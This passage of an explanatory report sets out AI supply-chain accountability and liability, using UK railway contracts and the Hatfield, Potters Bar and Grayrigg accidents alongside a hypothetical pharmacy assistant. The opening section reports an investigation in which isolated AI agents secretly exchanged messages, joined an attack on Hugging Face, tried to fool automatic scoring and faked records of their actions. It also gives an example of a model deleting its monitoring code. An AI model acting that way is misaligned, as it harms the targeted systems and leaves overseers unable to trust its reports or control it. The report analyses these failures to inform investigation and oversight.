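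OpenAI invited three outsiders to investigate. Two worked for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the third was chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. In their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) are unusually open about the terms of the investigation.

| What the investigators had | What they did not have |
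|---|---|
| Six days at OpenAI's offices, after an original plan of two | A free choice of dates and questions |
| About 1,300 agents' transcripts, including their reasoning text | The ability to run the model behind about 95 per cent of the agents |
| 1.2 million entries from the message board the agents used | Direct access to the data on OpenAI's systems |
| Conversations with nine OpenAI researchers | The last word on publishing confidential information |

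They could establish that roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had found a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed and were looking for a way to fool the automatic scoring.

The investigators, Wijk and colleagues, also concluded that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the scoring worked. Early accounts had said they wanted to steal the answers. The difference affects the remedy, because hiding the answers more carefully would not have removed the agents' interest in the scoring. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, gives a simpler example. If a model deletes the code that monitors it because it is confused, a filter that blocks such commands may be enough, but a model that did it deliberately would find a way around the filter.

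The agreement with OpenAI excluded most questions about prevention. The investigators did not examine how training had produced this behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well the safeguards had worked or whether OpenAI's planned changes would help. METR's requirements for a full investigation, as The Decoder describes them, include running all the models involved and searching the training data for similar behaviour, but the investigators could do neither.

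#### Who chose the evidence

OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. That search could easily miss agents that used the message board for something else. On a later visit, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts from a simpler search for any agent that had used the board. The investigators substantially expanded and revised their report over the return visits. If they had kept to the original two days, they would have published a less reliable report in good faith.

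Some of the evidence was also false, because in about 7 per cent of the transcripts agents had experimented with faking the record of their actions. The investigators found only small, obvious cases but could not rule out subtler ones.

The amount of material was another difficulty. If all three people worked all six days, each had to cover about 72 transcripts a day, and many ran to millions of words or word fragments. They therefore relied on AI agents to do much of the reading. The model they used, GPT-5.6 Sol, had taken a small part in the attack. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and they could not be sure that it never misled them. Future investigators should at least be able to check the results with another company's model.

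#### How independent it was

The investigators took no payment, but OpenAI gave them about $400,000 worth of model use for their analysis. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report. In return, the investigators could publish a statement on whether anything important had been removed without explanation. They wrote that nothing important had been removed except where the text said so.

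Commenters on LessWrong's copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, disagreed about how valuable this was. One refused to call the report independent because OpenAI controlled the terms and could decline to invite the same people again. That commenter wanted the kind of access that American transport investigators have. Another pointed out that OpenAI had twice let the team return for more data when the first set was insufficient.

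The report seems credible on the seven questions it covers, partly because it explains clearly where it might be wrong. The critics are right about the larger issue, which is that the company under investigation chose which questions an outsider could ask.

Readers have to piece the whole story together from several accounts. OpenAI's 37-page report covers a longer period than the investigators' 91 pages, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the company also engaged outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. Wijk and colleagues did not see that report before publication or check its claims. Hugging Face separately analyzed its own systems, whereas both of the investigators' main datasets came from OpenAI.

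### What an investigator needs

Suppose a customer dies after the medicines assistant tells her that two drugs are safe together. The chain blames the software firm's instructions, the software firm blames a change to the model, and the developer says the drug database returned the wrong record. An investigator would need four things to settle this.

Each firm should store its copied logs where neither the assistant nor the staff involved can alter them. The investigator will also want to put the same question to the same version of the model. After the break-in, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the main model, and told the investigators that its own researchers couldn't use it either. A developer may have good security reasons to lock a dangerous model away, but it should keep a secure way for investigators to run it.

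An investigator should have access to every firm involved. One hired by the pharmacy chain can read the chain's records and perhaps the software firm's, but may not be able to get the developer's, because the chain has no contract with the developer. RAIB avoids this problem because its inspectors have legal powers to enter railway property, take evidence and require people to answer questions. In the pharmacy case, access should also cover the company that supplies the drug database.

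An independent investigator chooses what to ask and what evidence to examine, can pursue any possible cause, and publishes without needing a firm's approval. Firms can correct factual errors and ask for the removal of trade secrets or details that would help an attacker. If a firm and the investigator disagree about a change, someone other than the firm should decide. Staff will speak more freely if the investigator doesn't also decide whom to punish, which a court or regulator can consider in its own inquiry.

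RAIB generally addresses its recommendations to the rail regulator, ORR, which passes them to the firms concerned and reports back on what they did. The three public inquiries after Ladbroke Grove produced 200 recommendations, and ORR says that all of them have been closed or addressed, though that doesn't show how well each remedy works. Even a simple repair can take years, as on the Cambrian Coast line.

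For the assistant, each recommendation should name the firm that will act, a date, and a test to show whether the fault is fixed. Someone must also rerun the test whenever the model changes, because a new instruction that stops the assistant from mixing up two drugs may work with this year's version and fail with the next, after everyone has marked the recommendation as closed.

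## Using contracts and liability to support the division

A firm that gains little from a repair may be slow to pay for it, even when an investigator recommends it. A contract or a compensation claim can give the firm a reason to act, but badly chosen terms can discourage it from acting if it loses money whenever it stops to fix something or admits a mistake. Britain's railway has faced both problems because its track and train firms pay one another for disruption.

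### How track and train firms pay for delays

Train operators on the main line run under track access contracts with Network Rail. Schedule 8 of each contract covers unplanned delays and cancellations, and Schedule 4 covers planned closures.

ORR's *Schedule 8 performance regime* (2021) explains how the payments for delays work. Each side has a benchmark, the average delay it is expected to cause, based largely on past performance. A firm that causes more delay than its benchmark pays, and one that causes less receives a bonus:

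payment = (actual delay − benchmark) × payment rate

For passenger trains, the rate is an estimate of the fares an operator will eventually lose because its trains run late. Suppose, using invented figures, that the benchmark for a group of trains is 2 minutes late on average and the rate is £10,000 a day for each minute. If track faults make the trains 2.5 minutes late on average, Network Rail pays £5,000 for that day.

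With the formula, the firms don't have to prove their actual losses after every incident, but they still have to agree on who caused each delay. Network Rail decides first. The operator can then offer other evidence and, if necessary, start a formal dispute.

All the money passes through Network Rail. If one operator's broken-down train delays another's, the first operator pays Network Rail and Network Rail pays the second, so the operators don't need contracts with each other. The regulator tries to set the rates so that Network Rail neither gains nor loses from these payments.

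One weakness of the contracts is that the passenger scheme uses the delay an operator causes to its own trains as a stand-in for the delay it causes to other operators, because there are gaps in the historical data. ORR accepts that this leaves operators with no strong additional incentive to avoid disrupting each other.

Under Schedule 4, Network Rail compensates operators when it closes a line for engineering work. The payments cover lost ticket sales and extra costs such as replacement buses, according to Network Rail's *Payments for planned disruption on the railway*. The regulator, ORR, intends these payments to make Network Rail plan closures efficiently (*PR23 final determination*). Open access operators, which run without a public service contract, receive compensation only for long or sustained disruption, according to ORR's *Track access guidance possessions regime* (2024).

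### Did the payments discourage repairs?

It makes sense for a track owner to pay when it closes a line. But these formulas cover lost fares and replacement buses, not the risk of leaving a defect unrepaired. A manager deciding whether to close a line now or in the autumn can see the compensation in the budget, while a derailment may seem remote.

A *New Statesman* editorial from May 2002, republished by the Evatt Foundation as *Another UK rail disaster*, argued that payments of this kind had delayed the new rail at Hatfield. It said Railtrack paid the operators penalties for a closure, and more if the work ran into a weekday morning. Railtrack then tried to recover the money from its contractor, who might rush the job as a result. The editorial was campaigning for public ownership and gave no figures, but it quoted Railtrack's former chief executive, Gerald Corbett, telling MPs that "there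 is a conflict between performance and safety".

RAIB's official report, *Derailment at Grayrigg* (2008), found that limited maintenance time on the West Coast Main Line contributed to the missed inspection there, but the published summary does not connect the shortage of time with compensation. Trains and maintenance staff compete for the same hours on a busy line, regardless of who pays compensation.

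In January 2026 the rail minister, Lord Hendy, told MPs that the railway was "full of people blaming each other" because their contracts made winning compensation matter more than running the service (Transport Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). He was defending his bill to reunite track and trains, and he was talking about poor service, not accidents. The payments plausibly delayed some repairs and soured some conversations, but none of this evidence shows how often.

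A railway that reunited track and trains would still need such contracts. Network Rail's *Track Access Contract (Publicly Specified Passenger Services)* (2026), a consultation draft, sets out terms between Great British Railways and other bodies that use its track, including clauses on performance, charges and liability.

The pharmacy chain's contract with the software firm should suspend any fixed monthly fee or minimum number of conversations during a safety stop. This would avoid the Schedule 4 problem, because a manager deciding whether to switch off the assistant could think about patients instead of those charges.

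Fixed payments are useful for events that the firms can easily date, such as a developer giving ten days' notice of a new model instead of thirty. They are a poor way to reward low counts of reported errors, since a firm can lower its count by reporting less.

### Potters Bar: paying before agreeing on blame

On 10 May 2002 a train from London to King's Lynn ran over faulty points at 97 mph, just before Potters Bar station. The last coach broke away, hit a bridge and ended up wedged under the station canopy. Six passengers and a woman walking under the bridge died, and more than 70 people were injured. Railtrack owned the points, and a contractor, Jarvis, maintained them.

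Jarvis suggested that someone had sabotaged the points. By May 2003 the Health and Safety Executive had concluded that the points were in poor condition because they had been wrongly adjusted and insufficiently maintained. The rail industry's own inquiry called sabotage "highly unlikely" but could not establish how the points had got into that state, Building reported. After three years, the inquiry had found no conclusive evidence of any one cause, according to Public Finance's *Inquiry finds flawed maintenance most likely cause of Potters Bar train crash* (2005).

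The families needed compensation before that answer came. In earlier crashes the industry had accepted liability first and divided it among the companies afterwards, but Liability Risk and Insurance's *Railtrack to fund Potters Bar compensation* explains that this was harder with three completely separate entities involved. Within months, Railtrack agreed to take the lead in settling claims and to treat them as if the industry had accepted liability. Network Rail and Jarvis formally accepted liability on 27 April 2004, while the investigation was still open (Network Rail, *Statement regarding Potters Bar rail crash*, 2004).

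Paying first and arguing later seems to have worked fairly well for many of the injured. A minister told Parliament in June 2004 that the companies had dealt with a significant percentage of claims and that most of the remaining claimants had received interim payments (Hansard, 2004).

An agreement about which firm pays does not settle how much the victim gets, and this one worked badly for some bereaved families. In the same debate the local MP, James Clappison, said that at least five of the seven had received offers most people would think low. The family of Agnes Quinlivan, the 80-year-old woman killed by falling masonry, had received only £10,000, for immediate expenses. The companies had promised to meet "legally justified claims", and Clappison complained that they were reading the law very strictly.

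### What the dispute did to learning

The Health and Safety Executive published three reports within about a year, two of them with recommendations, and was satisfied in 2004 that the industry was making progress on those recommendations. The families' solicitor was therefore too pessimistic about the engineering when telling The Independent that nobody was putting things right because nobody had accepted liability.

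Network Rail and Jarvis also took part in joint tests with the regulator and the police. *Potters Bar derailment investigation*, by Hawkins, the forensic firm that helped design the tests, reports that loose nuts on the points could move "astonishingly quickly" when they vibrated. According to the Health and Safety Commission, the investigators also shared their technical findings after Hatfield, long before they could publish a final report.

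Legal proceedings delayed the account of how the companies had let the points deteriorate. The Health and Safety Executive would not publish its final report on Potters Bar until any proceedings had finished or been ruled out. It was also holding back its progress reports on the recommendations from Hatfield and Potters Bar (Hansard, 2003). The inquest did not begin until June 2010 (Prior, 2010, *Potters Bar rail crash inquest begins eight years late*). Its jury found failures of inspection or maintenance, and the coroner warned that more people could die (Moynihan, 2010, *Potters Bar coroner warns of risk of further deaths*).

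Yet the most serious failure to learn arose largely within Network Rail, not from a dispute between firms. In May 2003 the Potters Bar investigators recommended that Network Rail base its maintenance of points on risk and on an understanding of their design. RAIB found that Network Rail agreed in principle but did not treat this as a priority for points with non-adjustable stretcher bars, the bars that hold the moving rails apart. Bars of that type failed at Grayrigg in 2007, when Network Rail was doing its own maintenance without a contractor.

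The court cases came later still. In May 2011 Network Rail was sentenced for failing to provide adequate standards and guidance on adjustable stretcher bars before Potters Bar. It was fined £3 million and ordered to pay £150,000 in costs, according to ORR. By then, similar failings over the fixed bars had contributed to the death at Grayrigg. Network Rail pleaded guilty over those failings in 2012, according to the sentencing remarks in *Office of Rail Regulation v Network Rail Infrastructure Plc* (Swift, 2012).

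Jarvis never stood trial because the regulator dropped the case in March 2011, after the company had gone into administration, a form of insolvency. RailUK reported that the evidence still gave a realistic prospect of conviction, but a long and expensive trial would have led to only a small fine, and members of the victims' families saw little value in it.

That left Network Rail, which taxpayers largely funded. The judge who sentenced it said that every pound of the fine was "a pound that is not going on rail safety", according to Channel 4 News (2011).

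Our software firm could disappear in the same way. If it is the smallest of the three firms and a serious claim bankrupts it, the chain can recover only what the firm's insurer will pay. The chain should see the insurance policy before launch and keep its own copy of the test records.

### When no customer will pay for a worthwhile fix

Suppose a developer could correct a fault in its model for $1 million, and the correction would prevent a loss of $50,000 at each of 100 deployers, or $5 million in all. The correction is worth making, but no single deployer would spend $1 million to save $50,000. The developer may not spend it either if others bear all the losses.

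What the developer does then depends partly on how much of the loss it has to bear.

| Developer's share of the loss | Cost to the developer of leaving the fault | Does the fix pay for itself? |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | No |
| 10% | $500,000 | No |
| 20% | $1 million | Breaks even |
| 50% | $2.5 million | Yes, with $1.5 million to spare |

Fixing the fault makes financial sense for the developer if it would otherwise bear more than a fifth of the loss. A contract could ensure this by making the developer liable for half of any loss that a fault in the model causes, but a low cap on liability would remove the incentive. With a cap of $5,000 per deployer, leaving the fault unfixed would cost the developer at most $500,000. In this example, the cap has to be above $10,000 per deployer for the fix to be worth paying for.

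The deployers could instead pay $10,000 each, and each would still be $40,000 better off. But a deployer that refuses to pay gets the corrected model anyway, and at least 21 deployers would have to join for the group to save more than $1 million. The developer can avoid this problem by making the correction and adding $10,000 to every deployer's bill, provided they believe the fault is real and won't leave over the price.

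Fear of losing customers might also be enough to make the developer fix the fault. If each deployer brings in $40,000 of profit, losing 25 of them would cost as much as the fix. But this works only if deployers know about the fault and can trace their losses to it, and a deployer that sees one strange failure every few months may not.

Putting the whole loss on the developer can discourage deployers from preventing it, even when they could do so for less. Suppose each deployer could prevent the same loss with its own $5,000 check. The checks would cost $500,000 in total, half the price of correcting the model, but a deployer that expected full compensation would have no financial reason to carry one out. Sharing the loss gives both sides a reason to take care.

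All these figures assume that every loss leads to a claim. If only one in five does, a developer that pays every claim in full pays $1 million and only breaks even on the fix. Patients who never learn that the assistant misled them will not claim, so liability is likely to produce too little care to prevent the harms that are hardest to notice.

### Reading a developer's terms

Four kinds of clause decide much of what happens between the developer and the software firm.

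**A liability cap** limits what one firm can recover from the other. Suppose the software firm pays the developer £60,000 a year, and their contract caps the developer's liability at one year's fees. If customers win £2 million from the software firm because the model confused two drugs, the firm can recover at most 3 per cent of that from the developer.

A liability cap can still be reasonable, because few firms can accept unlimited risk. Railway contracts cap what freight operators and Network Rail can owe each other each year. ORR explains that these caps are deliberately high, so that firms rarely reach them and keep their incentive to perform well. A freight operator can also pay an extra charge to limit its liability for any single incident.

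An **indemnity** is a promise to cover another firm's losses from a stated cause. If the software firm must indemnify the developer against every claim about its product, it also pays for faults in weights it can't change. Each firm should instead cover faults in the parts it controls, so that the developer covers the model and the software firm covers its own instructions and tools.

**An audit right** lets a customer check whether its supplier is doing what it promised. A developer with thousands of customers can't let each one carry out its own audit, but it could give them all the same independent auditor's report. The software firm should ask whether that report covers the model version it uses, and whether it covers the API as well as the developer's own app.

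**A notice duty** sets out what a supplier must tell its customers, and when. A promise to "notify customers of material changes" leaves the developer to decide what is material. The software firm needs the contract to list the changes that require notice, including new model versions, changes to filters and cuts to how long logs are kept. It also needs to know whether the developer can change the contract terms by posting new ones on its website.

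If the software firm can't negotiate any of this, it should first work out what the standard terms would cost it in a bad year. It could then insure against that amount, charge the chain more, or leave out the feature that creates most of the risk. Small buyers may also get better terms by negotiating together. A trade body for pharmacies could ask several developers for the same notice clause and use one developer's acceptance in bargaining with the others. If the assistant is high-risk, the software firm can also point to the written agreement that Article 25 requires.

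The railway's payment system is supposed to leave Network Rail, as the intermediary, neither richer nor poorer. The software firm is also an intermediary but lacks that protection. It might owe the chain £2 million under one contract and recover £60,000 from the developer under the other. The two contracts should be drafted together so that the firm promises the chain nothing about the model that the developer hasn't promised the firm.

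### Product liability in the European Union

A contract divides losses among the firms that signed it, but an injured customer may be able to sue under other rules, such as product liability law. The European Union revised its product liability rules in the Product Liability Directive of 2024, which member states must write into national law by December 2026.

According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), a court deciding under Article 7(2) whether a product is defective considers its reasonably foreseeable use and its ability to keep learning or gain new features after sale. A parent will foreseeably ask about a child's dose, so a line in the terms forbidding such questions may not protect the pharmacy firms. They also could not safely rely on tests from launch day if the assistant has since gained new functions.

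National laws may arrive late or differ in detail. Before the chain offers the assistant in Ireland, its lawyers should check these points in the Irish rules:

- whether the rules are in force, and which products they cover;
- how they treat software supplied over the internet, and whether the model counts as a component of the assistant;
- whether a firm that fine-tunes the model or otherwise substantially modifies the product takes on a manufacturer's liability;
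- whether a customer can claim the whole loss from any one of several liable firms.

The contracts matter more if a customer can recover all her damages from one firm. She would probably claim from the pharmacy chain, because she knows its name and it can afford to pay. The chain would then depend on its contract to recover the other firms' shares of the damages.

### What courts have decided so far

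Blycha and colleagues cite three North American cases that test the liability of firms at different points in the supply chain. The cases have reached very different stages.

| Case | Firm's role | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, British Columbia, 2024 | Deployer of a chatbot | Decided. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements |
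| *Mobley v. Workday*, California, 2024 | Supplier of software that screens job applicants | A judge allowed the claim that the supplier acted as the employer's agent to go ahead. This does not establish that the claim is true |
| *People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation*, filed 16 November 2026 | Developer | Allegations only |

*Moffatt* is a Canadian tribunal's decision, so it doesn't bind American or European courts, but its reasoning would make it harder for a pharmacy chain to blame its AI assistant. *Mobley* creates a risk for the software firm, because a supplier that carries out a customer's task may be liable for it along with the customer.

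California alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards or monitoring, and that it misled people about its safety work. The suit follows several alleged cyberattacks by OpenAI's agents, including the break-in at Hugging Face. If the state succeeds, the case could clarify what duties a developer has to people who aren't its customers. It would clarify less about how a developer and an integrator should share liability for a product they made together. The claim against Google over Character Technologies' chatbot is more relevant to that question.

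Blycha and colleagues also reject the defence that nobody could have predicted what an AI system would do. They point out that liability generally depends on whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact way it happened. Everyone involved can foresee that a medicines assistant will sometimes give advice about the wrong drug, even if nobody at the pharmacy foresaw a particular mix-up between two tablets.

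### Clauses for the pharmacy case

The contracts should include the duty table, the hazard record and the reporting deadlines, and give them priority over either supplier's standard terms. The firms also need the following clauses.

| Clause | What it provides | Which contract |
|---|---|---|
| Safety stop | The chain can switch the assistant off without owing fees or compensation while the firms investigate | Chain and software firm |
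| Short notice | The developer pays a fixed sum for each day by which its notice of a change falls short | Software firm and developer |
| Shared loss | Each firm covers losses from the parts it controls, and they share a loss equally until they know the cause | Both |
| Cap | The limit is high enough to leave each firm a reason to prevent the fault, and does not apply to a firm that concealed a known danger | Both |
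| Insurance | The software firm holds cover up to its cap and tells the chain if the policy lapses | Chain and software firm |
| First payment | The chain meets an injured customer's urgent costs within 14 days, without admitting fault, and recovers the other firms' shares later | Both |
| Failure of a firm | If a firm closes, the others receive its test records and the assistant's instructions | Both |

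The clause on first payments follows the Potters Bar arrangement. It is meant to let the chain pay a customer before anyone knows whether the model, the instructions or the drug database was at fault. The equal split is only temporary, and a small software firm may need a lower share.

### What no contract can settle

The customer has not signed any of these contracts. If the firms agree that the software firm will bear a loss, this doesn't oblige her to sue the software firm, and a liability cap between the firms does not by itself limit what she can claim from either.

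People outside the service are in a weaker position. If the assistant's agent tampers with a surgery's appointment system, the surgery may not know which companies were involved. Blycha and colleagues point out that current technical standards can show that an agent exists and has permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. They propose an official register that ties each agent to a responsible person or company. That could help the surgery find someone to sue, but only if the agent's owner had registered it, and the owners most likely to cause trouble have the least reason to register.

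The firms also cannot use a contract to escape criminal law or a regulator's orders, make an insolvent partner pay, or decide what the law will award for a death. The last of these was the Quinlivan family's main difficulty. Public rules have to cover these matters, and the firms can soften their effects only by choosing to pay more than the law requires.

### Does liability make firms careful or secretive?

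The $1 million fix illustrates the case for liability, because a developer that bears none of the loss needs some other reason to pay for the fix, such as conscience, regulation or fear of losing customers. The railway record offers only weak support for this argument, because the fine for Potters Bar came too late to prompt better maintenance at Grayrigg.

The argument against using liability is that a firm facing a claim will say less. Legal risk helped to close the railway's joint body on wheels and rails, and Jarvis clearly stood to benefit if the Potters Bar crash was blamed on sabotage. But Jarvis also took part in the joint tests on loose nuts, so the threat of liability didn't stop all cooperation. It seems to have interfered more with finding out who had neglected the points than with finding out how they failed.

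Under strict liability, a firm pays for harm even if it was not careless. Blycha and colleagues also object that firms may not use AI agents if they can't manage or insure this risk. That might be the right result for a product that nobody can insure at a reasonable price. But it would be a loss if a useful assistant disappeared because insurers had no failure data for pricing its coverage, and firms that hide their incidents make that more likely.

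The contract can reduce the conflict by making it more expensive for the software firm to conceal a fault than to report it. Suppose the contract caps the firm's liability to the chain at £1 million, and the firm discovers that the assistant has been confusing two blood-pressure drugs. The cap applies if the firm tells the chain that day, but not if it says nothing and the chain later finds an engineer's email describing the fault.
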